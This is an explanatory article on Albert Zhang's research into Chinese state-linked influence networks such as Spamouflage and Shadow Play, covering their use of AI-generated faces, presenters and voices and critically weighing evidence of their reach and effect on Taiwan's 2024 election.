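# Albert Zhang on AI-generated personas, presenters and video in Chinese influence campaigns

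## Albert Zhang's work and the Chinese fake-account network he tracked

Albert Zhang investigates covert online campaigns that serve the Chinese government. He began this work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, and continues it at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. When he started, the fake accounts mostly posted crude cartoons and copied slogans, using profile photos taken from elsewhere. The campaigns began using generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, speech or video on request) while he was tracking them, so his publications give a fairly continuous record of what it changed.

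An influence operation is a planned effort to shape opinion or decisions in another country. Zhang studies covert Chinese operations, in which the people responsible hide who they are. Social-media companies usually act against these operations as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. Each fake account has a persona, an invented identity with a name, a picture, a biography and a manner of posting. Attribution is the judgement of who runs an operation, along with the evidence for that judgement and how much confidence it deserves.

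Reach is the number of people who saw the content, and researchers usually estimate it from views or subscribers. Authentic engagement means likes, comments and shares by real people outside the operation. Since operators can like and share their own posts from other fake accounts, a count of likes alone is weak evidence of authentic engagement.

Albert Zhang's page in The Org, a careers directory, lists a master's degree in pure mathematics and a law degree, both from the University of Melbourne, and a post at ASPI from 2020. His early ASPI reports in APO's catalogue include *Retweeting through the great firewall*, a study he wrote with seven co-authors about a campaign aimed at Chinese speakers outside the mainland. His author page at CHOICE, which includes an article from April 2024, still describes him as an ASPI analyst. OpenAI (2026) lists him as a member of its Intelligence and Investigations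 staff.

### Spamouflage

Zhang spent most of his ASPI years tracking a network known by two names. Graphika, a social-media analytics firm, named it "Spamouflage Dragon" in 2019, later shortened to Spamouflage, because its fake or hijacked accounts posted mostly spam before turning to politics. The cybersecurity firm Mandiant calls it Dragonbridge. *Gaming public opinion* (Zhang, Hoja and Latimore, 2023) traces its activity back to 2017. Its early targets were the Hong Kong protests and Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman who had become a critic of the Communist Party.

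The attribution to the Chinese state dates to August 2019, when Twitter published data on 936 accounts, part of a larger network of around 200,000, and said it had reliable evidence of a coordinated state-backed operation. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported links to individuals associated with the Chinese government. The network kept operating after both announcements. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Much Ado About ‘Somethings’* (2024), Meta removed another 7,704 accounts and 954 pages in 2023 and called the operation the largest cross-platform one it had ever disrupted.

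Who runs the accounts is less certain. Zhang and his colleagues suspected a commercial contractor or "internet commentators", whom Chinese local authorities pay to steer online discussion. They thought soldiers or intelligence officers less likely because the operators' security was so careless.

### How Zhang links an account to the network

Because outside researchers cannot see a platform's login records, Zhang looks for similarities between posts, usually starting with a phrase or a hashtag. For *#StopAsianHate* (2021), an article in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, he searched Twitter for posts that paired the slogan of a real movement against anti-Asian violence with the name of Li-Meng Yan, a Hong Kong doctor who claimed that a Chinese laboratory had created the Covid-19 virus. He found more than 30,000 tweets and retweets from over 6,000 suspicious accounts, all using the same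 memes and the same slightly broken English sentences.

He then looks at when the accounts post. Activity in that campaign matched Beijing business hours, fell at weekends and almost stopped during the Chinese Labour Day holiday from 1 to 5 May. In *Musk’s Twitter takeover comes as the CCP steps up its targeting* (The Strategist, November 2022), Zhang and his ASPI colleague Danielle Cave did the same analysis for tweets abusing Vicky Xu, an ASPI researcher. At least 199 accounts had posted about 582 such tweets in eleven days. Of those tweets, 92% appeared between 9 am and 5 pm Beijing time, with a marked gap between noon and 2 pm, when offices break for lunch.

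An account's older posts and its picture can link it to earlier campaigns. If a profile that now complains about a mine spent last year attacking Yan or Guo, and uses the same face in its picture as an account Twitter has suspended, it is more likely that the same operator is behind both.

The operators sometimes reveal themselves by mistake. Zhang describes two cases in The Strategist's *Pro-CCP inauthentic social media accounts shift focus to the Quad* (2022), which covers a campaign against the Quad, the partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. An account called "Catherine" posted a screenshot of its operator's desktop. The bookmarks included a Chinese-language site for accessing the foreign internet, and the operator was monitoring several of Yan's Twitter accounts. Another account had pasted its instructions into a tweet.

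The attribution rests on new accounts resembling older ones, which in turn resemble those that Twitter attributed to the Chinese state in 2019. It can be no more reliable than Twitter's original judgement, and each further comparison risks including a commercial spammer or an imitator. DFRLab's *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023) notes that outsourcing has made attribution harder, leaving investigators to infer who is responsible from similar tactics and from whose political interests the messages serve. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Analysis of the Pro China Propaganda Network Targeting International Narratives* reports no strong attribution signals and allows that third parties selling amplification might account for some of the activity.

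### The campaign against Lynas

The method is easiest to follow in a case that Zhang wrote up alone, in *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (2022). Lynas Rare Earths is an Australian mining company and the only significant producer outside China of rare earths, which are metals used in electric vehicles, semiconductors and weapons. From March 2022, ASPI followed fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram that accused Lynas of poisoning the area around its refinery in Malaysia. Zhang assessed that the accounts likely belonged to Spamouflage because they had earlier posted smears of Yan, reused profile images from suspended accounts, and matched the posting patterns of past versions of the network. Mandiant independently identified the same campaign at about the same time.

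Most of the personas were Western women. One, "Joy Greene", shared a collage combining real photographs of a 2019 protest against Lynas with pictures of sick people. One of these pictures showed a child near an unrelated mine in Guatemala, and another showed skin lesions from arsenic poisoning unrelated to the company. An Instagram account invited people to a protest dated three years earlier. Posting increased after Lynas announced a US$120 million Pentagon contract in June 2022 for a plant in Texas. The accounts replied to every tweet with the #Lynas hashtag within a few days, and they also targeted Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company.

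Zhang inferred from the custom-made images in the American part of the campaign that the operators had their own graphic designers. He reported no AI-generated material.

Interactions were low on every platform, although the volume of posts pushed some of them to the top of Twitter's results for searches such as "Lynas pollution". One user who followed investments replied that they had not known of the allegations and were shocked by them. One Facebook post received 126 likes, although the account that published it had never received an interaction before. Zhang could not tell whether the likes came from real people. Such a jump would be expected if the operators had bought the likes or supplied them from their other accounts, but it would look the same from outside if the post had happened to find a sympathetic audience.

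### "Gaming public opinion"

ASPI published its longest report on the network in April 2023, with Zhang as lead author and Tilla Hoja and Jasmine Latimore as contributors. They reviewed 51 public reports on Chinese operations published between August 2017 and December 2022, and added their own case, a campaign in which Spamouflage accounts had been claiming since 2021 that American intelligence agencies were recklessly hacking China and other countries. They named it Operation Honey Badger, after the title of a browser tab visible in a screenshot that one operator had posted by accident.

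Their dataset for 2022 holds about 4,000 items: 3,560 tweets, 209 forum posts, 126 Reddit posts, 71 posts on the Chinese platform Weibo, 37 blog posts and 10 Facebook posts. Posting peaked just after 23 February 2022, when a laboratory at the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin published a report accusing the US National Security Agency of a decade of hacking. The team found over 200 more accounts by searching Chinese sites for the same screenshots. Several showed locations in Jiangsu province. One had checked in on Weibo in the city of Yancheng, and another followed only the Yancheng traffic police.

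The authors describe Chinese operations as "more frequent, increasingly sophisticated and increasingly effective" in serving the Party's goals. The first two claims have decent support. The accounts had spread to at least 40 platforms and about a dozen languages, and some personas had improved. The best example is "Erin Chew", a fake Twitter account modelled on a real Erin Chew who works for an Asian Australian advocacy group. It belonged to a small set of accounts that promoted a fringe party in Australia and drew more genuine responses than the rest of the network. But Cave and Zhang had written in The Strategist five months earlier that this set was in its infancy and had not yet had any serious impact.

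The claim "increasingly effective" is much harder to reconcile with the report's own appendix, which records the impact of each known operation. Of the thirteen entries for 2022, nine describe low, little or limited engagement or impact. The one entry with an audience in the millions concerns real influencers from Xinjiang who repeated state messages while appearing as themselves, so it isn't evidence about fake accounts. In Honey Badger, one central tweet had 461 replies, apparently from other accounts in the network, but no likes or retweets. Articles by one of the Yancheng-linked accounts had at most seven readers each. The report instead cites contracts that Qi An Xin won abroad as evidence of impact, but it doesn't connect any buyer's decision to a post.

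The network was also active on YouTube, and Google's counts for that platform fit the appendix better than they fit the headline claim. The counts are old, but they cover the relevant years. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* describes most of the output as low-quality content with no political message.

| Year of removal | Channels disabled | Channels with no subscribers | Videos with no views | Videos with under 100 views |
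|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53,177 | 58% | about 42% | 83% |
| 2023 | over 57,000 | 80% | 30% | over 65% |

The 2022 figures come from the South China Morning Post's *Pro-China propaganda network floods Google’s YouTube with spam*, and the 2023 figures come from Google, which saw "practically no organic engagement from real viewers". The counts include only channels that Google found and shut down, so they would miss any operation good enough to escape notice. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own review.

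In The Strategist, Cave and Zhang object that engagement counts leave out the effect on the people targeted. A woman who gets hundreds of threats under her own tweets suffers whether or not anyone else reads them, and some of the journalists under attack cut back their presence online. This objection is fair, and it probably shows that the campaigns worked as harassment, but it does not support the claim that the network was changing public opinion.

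The 2023 report predicts in one sentence that language models will probably let the Party scale up its covert operations and write more persuasive propaganda. It cites two earlier studies of possible misuse but no observed case.

### Real, recycled and generated faces

AI did contribute profile pictures in these years, but the evidence for this is thin. Three kinds of picture are easy to confuse. A stolen picture shows a real person and was taken from elsewhere on the web, so a reverse image search may find the original. A recycled picture has already been used by another fake account, which makes it useful to an investigator. A generated picture shows a person who doesn't exist, so there is no original to find.

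Zhang and Cave describe the network's use of AI-generated pictures most clearly in *Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression* (The Strategist, June 2022), which examines a campaign against Jiayang Fan, a writer at the New Yorker. At least 367 fake accounts started and spread a hashtag calling her a traitor. Most accounts in the network used photographs of real women taken from other websites, and "some" used AI-generated pictures. The article shows examples of these but gives no count. Zhang's articles on Lynas and on the Quad do not mention generated pictures.

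Zhang and colleagues list AI-generated profile photos among the marks that tie Honey Badger to Spamouflage, and give one account as an example. Another generated photo belongs to "Lori Gutierrez", a likely Spamouflage account that appears in a case about official amplification. T-House, the opinion section of the state broadcaster CGTN, posted a tweet at 3:38 pm. "Lori Gutierrez" posted the same text at 4:32 pm, and China's consul-general in Karachi followed that night. The report's own timestamps show that the state outlet posted first, although the report presents the case as officials repeating a fake account's words.

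In July 2023, Zhang and Cave (2023) went further in *China’s cyber interference narrows in on Australian politics and policy*. They called generated images of faces, artwork, animals and horse riders a common tactic of past campaigns and linked to an example of each, but again gave no total. Other firms had reported generated faces in the network as early as 2020, so there is little reason to doubt that the practice existed. The ASPI work does not establish how widespread it was or whether it made anyone more likely to trust an account. Most accounts in the 2023 campaign drew little or no engagement. Among the exceptions, the Commonwealth Bank's official account replied to a complaint about branch closures, and a business owner with over 22,000 followers replied to an account with four. Zhang and Cave attributed the second reply to the network's habit of flooding popular hashtags.

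### The dispute over attribution

The most detailed attack on this work came from an interested party, the Australian Citizens Party, a fringe party that ASPI says the fake accounts had been promoting. Its August 2023 article, *ASPI’s ‘cyber-interference’ allegations*, by Melissa Harrison, argues that ASPI's standards for blaming Beijing are very low. Harrison notes that several countries and Western Australia share Beijing's time zone, and that many of the supposed Chinese bots also praised Marco Rubio, a well-known critic of China. She also argues that a browser tab is poor evidence for the name of a government operation, and notes that the US State Department paid for the report.

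Some of this criticism is valid. Activity during office hours in one time zone proves little, although a lunch break and a lull over the Chinese Labour Day holiday narrow the possibilities considerably. The name Honey Badger does rest on one screenshot, and ASPI calls it only possible. ASPI disclosed in the report's acknowledgements that the State Department's Global Engagement Center funded the work. The funding does not make the findings false, but it matters more than usual because the case study concerns accusations against the American government, which was therefore paying for research into its own accusers. ASPI said it could not verify what US intelligence agencies had done.

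Zhang and colleagues are also more careful than the Australian Citizens Party allows. They say they lacked the public evidence to conclude "with full confidence" that the Yancheng police or people affiliated with the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, ran the accounts directly. They add that their assessments depend on the accuracy and completeness of earlier public reports. The party treats the first admission as proof that the analysis shows nothing, which is too strong. Cave and Zhang write in The Strategist that Twitter, which could see data that ASPI could not, publicly confirmed in 2022 that Spamouflage was behind the harassment of the women journalists.

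On 17 April 2023, the month the report appeared, the US Justice Department unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. It alleged that they belonged to a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group and had created thousands of fake personas, on Twitter and elsewhere, to harass Chinese dissidents. In an endnote, Zhang and colleagues write that these officers were possibly running some of the Spamouflage accounts. No court has tested the allegations, and they do not settle who was posting from Yancheng, but they support the link to the ministry that the ASPI team had drawn from check-ins, follower lists and a screenshot.

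## Shadow Play: AI-narrated YouTube videos with 120 million views

Spamouflage was using AI presenters, computer-generated people who read a script on video, about a year before ASPI exposed Shadow Play. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, examines two videos that the network's accounts promoted in late 2022. Both carried the logo of a made-up news outlet called Wolf News. In one, a male presenter attacked the US government over gun violence. In the other, a woman urged China and the United States to cooperate on the world's economic recovery.

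Graphika first thought the presenters were paid actors. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both came from the catalogue of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI presenters for training and marketing. Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and the software took minutes to make a video. Graphika thought the savings in money and time were the main benefit to the operators, whose scripts were still full of grammatical errors. None of the videos had more than 300 views. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's vice president of intelligence, told AFP, in a story carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that despite the technology the videos were much the same as the network's usual spam.

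In December 2023, ASPI reported a campaign with a far larger apparent audience, which it called Shadow Play. At least 30 YouTube channels had published more than 4,500 videos since mid-2022, and had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. ASPI analyst Jacinta Keast spoke for the research. Radio Free Asia's *China uses AI to generate propaganda on YouTube, report finds* names her as the report's author, and ASPI lists the accompanying Strategist article, ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023), under her name. Zhang commented on the campaign a month later in his own article about Taiwan's election.

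### How the channels worked

Most Shadow Play videos were video essays, a popular form on YouTube. A synthetic voice read a script arguing a case over stock footage and computer-rendered images. AI presenters were a minor part of the campaign. At least one channel used a Synthesia presenter, and another used one made by Sogou, a Chinese technology company. ASPI believed this was the first time a Chinese company's AI presenter had appeared in an influence operation.

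ASPI grouped the content into six narratives. The two most prominent were that China was winning the technology war with the United States and that it was winning the competition for rare earths and other critical minerals. The others were that America was heading for collapse and its alliances were fracturing, that the dollar and the US economy were weak, that China and Russia were responsible powers, and that China could be trusted to build large infrastructure abroad. Some claims were false. Several channels announced that China had produced a 1-nanometre chip without a lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Another claim was that some Southeast Asian countries had adopted the yuan as their currency, according to a New York Times extract in beSpacific's *Pro-China YouTube Network Used AI to Malign US Report Finds*.

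Cyber Daily's *Massive Chinese disinformation campaign uncovered on YouTube* (2023) explains how ASPI found the network. In late October 2023, ASPI's researchers noticed a post on X, probably by a real user, that shared a video from the channel Deepin Moments about Iran's use of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The post went up within hours of the video and had more than 200,000 views, and the researchers could find no earlier trace of the story online. After identifying a few similar channels, they opened a new YouTube account, trained its recommendations on videos from those channels, and followed the recommendations to more channels.

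Four of the channels covered a sale of Chinese buses to Nicaragua, and all four showed the same English-language news page 30 seconds in. Someone had apparently recut one video several times to get past YouTube's spam detection. Many channels also listed one another's names among their search keywords. China Hub, China Charged and two others, for example, all listed China Focus. The Conversation's *An AI-driven influence operation is spreading pro-China propaganda across YouTube* credits cross-promotion with building the audience. The keywords show that the operators tried cross-promotion, but not how many viewers it brought in.

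### What the view count can show

Dividing 120 million views by 4,500 videos gives an average of about 27,000 views a video. Very different distributions would produce the same average, so a typical video may have had far fewer views. If 45 of the videos had two million views each, they would account for 90 million, and the other 4,455 would average fewer than 7,000.

Audiences can be spread unevenly across a network's channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examines a later network of 26 channels with over 1.8 billion views in total. One channel had more than a billion of those views, and the smallest channel had thirteen subscribers. View and subscription totals also count some people more than once. Someone who watched ten Shadow Play videos added at least ten views, and someone who subscribed to five of the channels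 is counted five times among the 730,000 subscribers.

ASPI's search method probably also made Shadow Play look more successful than it was. The search relied on YouTube's recommendations, so it was less likely to find channels that YouTube never recommended. Google's figures for Spamouflage include every channel it removed, even those with no subscribers. This difference makes Shadow Play look better by comparison, though it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two operations.

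ASPI could not tell whether the view and subscriber counts were real, artificially inflated or a mixture, and said YouTube would have to investigate. It did see signs of a real audience in the comments. Keast told Radio Free Asia that some viewers had complained that the voices were artificial. Such complaints are better evidence of real viewers than praise would be, because an operator buying comments would have little reason to include criticism.

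Graphika researchers Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) were later more sceptical. In *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI in influence operations, they say that the videos failed to gain organic engagement. Some had no comments, and others had comments that likely came from fake accounts. They do not say how many videos they checked. Their screenshots show the network's most recent uploads, whereas ASPI did its research before YouTube removed most of the channels, so they may have looked at different videos from ASPI. The complaints about the voices and the X post about BeiDou make it likely that some real people were watching, though nobody outside YouTube can say how many.

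### How much of the reach AI explains

ASPI wrote that the campaign was using AI-generated presenters and voices "to broaden its reach and scale". The claim about scale is easy to accept. Keast told the New York Times that AI let the operators make large amounts of persuasive content very cheaply. Their titles and scripts often read like literal translations from Chinese, so without synthetic voices the operators would probably have had to hire English-speaking narrators for thousands of videos.

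The effect of AI voices on reach is much harder to establish, because ASPI had no comparable set of human-narrated videos. A fair test would compare channels that covered the same topics at the same rate, some with human narrators and some with synthetic ones. Without that comparison, AI voices could have attracted viewers, made no difference or driven some away, even with 120 million views. The complaints in the comments are weak evidence that they drove some viewers away.

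Wolf News is one reason to doubt that AI attracts an audience by itself. Zhang (2024), in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, nevertheless warned that Spamouflage was adopting tactics like those of Shadow Play, a "similar but distinct" campaign, and might also gather a large audience. Five months later, Google reported that Spamouflage was using more AI but still getting low engagement on YouTube. This suggests that Spamouflage had not copied whatever made Shadow Play popular, though it could still have succeeded later.

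Volume is a more plausible cause, and AI contributed to it indirectly, since cheaper videos meant more chances of a hit. But Spamouflage also published many videos, and hardly anyone watched them. Shadow Play's operators made videos about chips, electric cars and giant construction projects in a format that YouTube viewers already liked, whereas most Spamouflage uploads were low-quality filler.

YouTube's recommendations probably also brought in many of the views. ASPI's search showed that YouTube would recommend these channels to an account that had watched similar ones. DFRLab suspected that recommendations also promoted the war channels it studied in 2026, because some seemed to have far more views than their subscribers could supply. The operators of that network also switched their channels' topics together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later, on some channels, to Iran,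 as if testing which conflict drew the most viewers. Without AI, they would need a larger staff to change topics so quickly.

Most likely, AI made it affordable to produce many passable videos, while the choice of topic and YouTube's recommendations determined how many people saw them. No published study has measured how much each contributed.

### Who ran the channels

ASPI thought it likely, on fairly good evidence, that a Mandarin speaker ran the campaign. Besides the translated phrases, many of the stories had first appeared in mainland Chinese media and hardly anywhere else. The operator's behaviour did not closely match that of any known state actor. ASPI's preliminary view was that the operator "could be a commercial actor" working with some state direction, funding or encouragement. Keast went a little further, telling Radio Free Asia that it was "probably" a campaign directed or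 supported by the Chinese state and carried out by a contractor or a patriotic company.

The main evidence for state involvement is the pro-Beijing content and the apparent lack of interest in making money. One channel had accepted payments from US and Canadian companies towards the cost of its videos. But Keast said a purely commercial operator would have tried harder to earn money from the channels and would have improved the voices that viewers complained about.

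This argument is suggestive at best. A business that makes thousands of cheap videos may find that better voices aren't worth the expense, and content that suits a government can also make money. DFRLab's *Fringe YouTube channels promote pro-Kremlin narratives in Africa* (2024) describes twenty channels that resembled Shadow Play. They used near-identical scripts and thumbnails, promoted one another's videos, and may have used AI narration. Together they had over 400 million views. DFRLab traced two of them to companies in South Africa and Cameroon, and found that some channels carried advertising or asked for donations. One estimate put two channels' earnings at $100 to $300 a video. Investigators who judged those channels only by whose interests they served might have considered only the Russian government.

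ASPI sent its findings to YouTube on 7 December 2023, and by the next day YouTube had removed 19 channels, ten for coordinated inauthentic behaviour and nine for spam. Neither label identifies who ran the channels. Huntley (2024), in *TAG Bulletin*, lists the influence operations Google shut down that quarter. The only China-linked entry for December covers 1,953 YouTube channels and 52 blogs belonging to a network Google had reported before. The list does not mention Shadow Play.

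The network was probably larger than ASPI's count, which left out similar channels ASPI had seen in Indonesian. In January 2024, Le Monde and ASPI identified more than ten French-language channels, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated 'Shadow Play' YouTube Channels Spread Pro-China Disinformation* (2024), an automatically written summary of press coverage.

### Other effects, and the call for AI labels

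ASPI argued that influence operations should not be judged by engagement alone. It also pointed to the harm done by harassment, the crowding-out of genuine creators, the contamination of data used to train language models, and the spread of stories into wider discussion. Harassment has little bearing on Shadow Play, which mostly targeted countries and companies. ASPI gave no measurements of crowding-out or contaminated training data. Only spread has an observed example, as the BeiDou story reached X and other platforms within hours.

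It mainly proposed that social-media and technology companies require users to disclose AI-generated audio, video and images. ASPI also wanted companies to explicitly ban the use of their products in influence operations. According to Cyber Daily, it asked suppliers of stock images and synthetic speech to monitor more closely how customers used their products.

A platform can enforce a disclosure rule without knowing who runs a channel, which is an advantage in a case like Shadow Play, where the operator was unknown. But the rule depends on honest users or reliable detection, and many ordinary creators also use synthetic voices, so a label would not separate propaganda from other videos. The channels in DFRLab's 2026 study did not disclose their AI presenters or invented scenes, although YouTube by then had rules on synthetic content. As of 23 March 2026, 23 of the 26 channels were still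 active.

### Later networks on YouTube

Other operators later used much the same method. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) reports on AI-generated videos that had more than five million views before YouTube suspended most of the channels. The closest comparison with Shadow Play is Neylan, Nazari and colleagues' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (May 2026), which identified at least 29 channels that had published over 7,300 videos between March and December 2025. Shadow Play had a similar number of channels but took about a year and a half to publish 4,500 videos, so the newer channels were producing nearly three times as many a month.

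Much of the work was automated. Many videos had AI narration and synthetic thumbnails, and still carried the watermark of InVideo, a service that generates videos from written instructions. Five channels with names such as "Pulse Point Updates" were all created on 23 June 2025 and posted their first videos two days later. Some of the content was false, including reports of clashes between Philippine and Malaysian warships, which both navies denied.

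The researchers reported ranges as well as a total, and the ranges show how uneven the viewership was. One group of channels focused mainly on the Philippines and usually had between 1,000 and 4,000 subscribers each. Many of its videos reached up to 20,000 views, and a few reached 100,000. In the other group, aimed mostly at Canadians, most videos had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, but some came close to a million. Both groups made their videos in nearly the same way, which supports the view that topic and audience matter a good deal. However, the channels aimed at Canadians also tended to post more often, so this is not a controlled comparison.

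Neylan and colleagues found no conclusive link to any state and could not establish whether the operators wanted money or influence. They suggest that someone might be building up channels to push chosen messages later, but they report nothing that confirms this. Many of the videos about the Philippines had glorifying titles but no coherent message, and advertising income would explain such videos at least as well as a plan to use the channels for influence later.

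## AI presenters in the campaign against Taiwan's 2024 election

Zhang's most detailed account of AI video is about Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China and wanted the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) to lose. President Tsai Ing-wen had served the maximum two terms, so the party's candidate was her vice-president, Lai Ching-te. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), is more open to Beijing's positions than the DPP is.

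Zhang published his findings in The Strategist on 18 January, five days after the vote. He described two operations. One, very likely Spamouflage, used AI presenters. The other relied on purported leaks and a forged DNA test, and he reported no AI-generated material in it.

### The "Secret History" videos

Much of what Spamouflage posted about the election resembled its earlier posts. Its most common story was that Lai and his running mate had secretly agreed to buy US$65 billion of American weapons in return for help winning. Other posts accused the foreign minister, Joseph Wu, of having affairs and used doctored pictures that placed women beside him.

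On 2 January the accounts began promoting a 318-page document called "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", which falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Someone had uploaded it to Zenodo, an open repository for research data, where Spamouflage operators had earlier put a document blaming the United States for Covid-19. Most of the file's metadata was missing, but what remained showed that its author had used WPS, a Chinese word processor little used outside the mainland. The accounts also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators.

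Between 4 and 10 January, Spamouflage channels posted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document, and YouTube then suspended all the channels. Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) reports that most of the accounts were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted nothing else. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, exposed them on the morning of 9 January. Channels that lasted only a few days and had no earlier videos had little chance of finding viewers, whereas Shadow Play's channels had been building their audience for well over a year.

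Google counted thousands of videos and comments, which is compatible with Zhang's figure, since his was a minimum and excluded comments. Google called this the largest Spamouflage campaign using generative AI that it had seen. The videos imitated news broadcasts and varied widely in quality, with some hosts who looked real at first glance and others who were obviously animated. Neither Google nor Zhang gives view counts for these videos, but Google found almost no engagement from real users and noted that the Taiwanese press had remarked on the low views.

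Google has an interest in reporting that its removals worked, but it also has data that nobody else can see. Its finding is weaker for other platforms. In *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, a review for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Li (2024) cites Taiwan's Investigation Bureau as saying that Facebook fan pages, some with operators in Cambodia and Myanmar, shared the AI videos with local Taiwanese groups that normally discuss entertainment, religion and community affairs. Members of those groups were more likely to be real voters than the subscribers of a three-day-old YouTube channel, but Li does not estimate how many of them watched.

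Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, published in April 2024, discusses the campaign under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". This was the first time Microsoft's analysts had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. The report also describes audio clips, posted by Spamouflage on election day, in which Terry Gou, the owner of Foxconn, seemed to endorse another candidate. The voice was probably a synthetic copy of Gou's. He had dropped out of the presidential race in November. YouTube acted before many people had heard the clips.

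Accounts differed on which part of the Chinese state was responsible. Zhang tied Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement. An unnamed Taiwanese security official thought the Tsai videos looked like the work of the Ministry of State Security, a separate intelligence agency, according to Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024). The official pointed out that the videos contained phrases people in Taiwan do not routinely use. Those phrases suggest a mainland author but don't show which ministry was responsible.

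### Tracing the presenters to their makers

Zhang also tried to identify the software. At least one video appeared to use a "speaking portrait", a photorealistic AI presenter made by D-ID, a US-based company. Only paying subscribers could use that presenter, so D-ID may well have had a payment record that could help identify the operator. Zhang wrote that ASPI was not suggesting D-ID had knowingly cooperated.

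Another video appeared to come from Weta365, an app made by the Chinese AI company Mobvoi. Li Zhifei, a former Google scientist, founded Mobvoi with funding from Sequoia Capital China, Google and Volkswagen. Google's video platform, YouTube, later had to remove output from the app. Citing the Taipei Times, Zhang also says that operators edited some videos in CapCut, a program from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Microsoft says they also used CapCut to produce the AI presenters.

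Zhang tied two of the 490 videos, about 0.4%, to a named maker of AI presenters. This shows that the operators could get both products, but not how many videos they made with either one. Zhang does not say how many of the 490 videos had a presenter.

Zhang is also more critical of Mobvoi than of D-ID. Weta365's website had a case study of Chinese police officers using the app to make training videos, and he inferred that Mobvoi might be cooperating more deeply with China's security or intelligence services. That is possible, but police forces buy a lot of ordinary software, and the case study shows only that some officers were customers. Whoever made the Weta365 video could have signed up for the app, just as someone signed up for D-ID.

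### Purported leaks and a forged DNA test

Zhang considered the other operation more sophisticated. On 17 December 2023 an anonymous user posted what purported to be leaked Taiwanese government documents on the hacker forum BreachForums. According to one document, Taiwan's military intelligence was paying for a podcast as part of a media war against the mainland. Accounts on X shared the post at least 82 times. On 4 January HK01, a Hong Kong news site launched by a pro-Beijing businessman, covered similar documents that it had reportedly received by email.

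Three days later another BreachForums user uploaded a DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers thought it was probably fake, and Zhang agreed. The numbers didn't line up with their columns, and the box where a laboratory would normally state its conclusion didn't contain one.

Fake accounts then mentioned "Lai Ching-te's illegitimate son" nearly 20,000 times on X, Facebook, YouTube and other forums. More than 13,000 of these came on 12 January, the day before the vote. Zhang linked the accounts to a China-based network that Meta had exposed in 2023, because almost all the X accounts had retweeted one of that network's known accounts. They posed as Indians and mostly attacked India's ruling party, in posts aimed at users in the state of Manipur. One account, "Ayush Satyal", was supposedly based in Nepal and used a real engineer's photograph.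 Its only post in Chinese was about Lai's DNA test.

These mentions came from the fake accounts themselves, so they measure only the operators' output. A network can publish 13,000 posts in a day without any voter reading them, and an account that usually writes about Manipur is unlikely to have many Taiwanese followers. Estimating reach would require view counts, or replies and shares by real users, and Zhang reports neither.

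Newspapers were a better way for the rumour to reach voters. The peak in posts on 12 January coincided with a story about the allegation in the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper that reportedly takes instructions from the Chinese Communist Party's Taiwan Affairs Office. Zhang does not establish whether the story prompted the posts, or how many people read it.

The rumour also circulated as an AI-altered video, which Zhang's article does not mention. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025) summarises a study of the video by Wang. It was a version of one of Lai's campaign films, altered with synthetic speech and lip movements so that he seemed to admit to having the child. It first appeared in November 2023, but its mass distribution began on 9 January, when accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok posted it simultaneously.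 Hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups shared it. Wang found that public interest in the rumour then jumped and that supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively. Opinion in Taiwan as a whole did not change significantly.

This is the best evidence that any AI content in the campaign affected voters, but it is weak. The DNA test had appeared two days before the video's mass distribution began, thousands of fake posts about the test followed, and the election was four days away. Comparing ratings before and after 9 January can't separate the video's effect from that of everything else that happened that week, including the usual hardening of opinion before an election.

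### Effect on the election

Zhang judged that the operations probably had a minimal impact on the election results. He gave most of the credit to Taiwanese civil society groups such as Doublethink Lab, Cofacts and the Taiwan FactCheck Center, which often investigate false stories before government agencies can respond. He also gave the government some credit for warning the public and cracking down on fake polls.

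The election results are poor evidence of whether the campaign worked. Lai won the presidency, which suggests that Beijing failed, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature, which could equally count as a success for Beijing. Zhang thought the lost majority more likely reflected discontent with the party's domestic policies and the cost of living. He also reports that one DPP legislator, Lin Ching-yi, lost her seat after Spamouflage accounts had harassed her with sexual insults, but he doesn't claim that the harassment caused her defeat.

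Others were similarly cautious. The German Marshall Fund's *Voting in Beijing's Shadow* concludes that domestic politics probably played a bigger role than Chinese interference. Taiwan News reported that Doublethink Lab's analysts found it difficult to tell manipulation from genuine opinion and left open how much influence the operations had. Niven (2024), in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*, points out that damaging the DPP's electoral chances is only one of Beijing's aims. An operation that changed no votes could still have reduced people's trust in elections, which vote counts don't measure.

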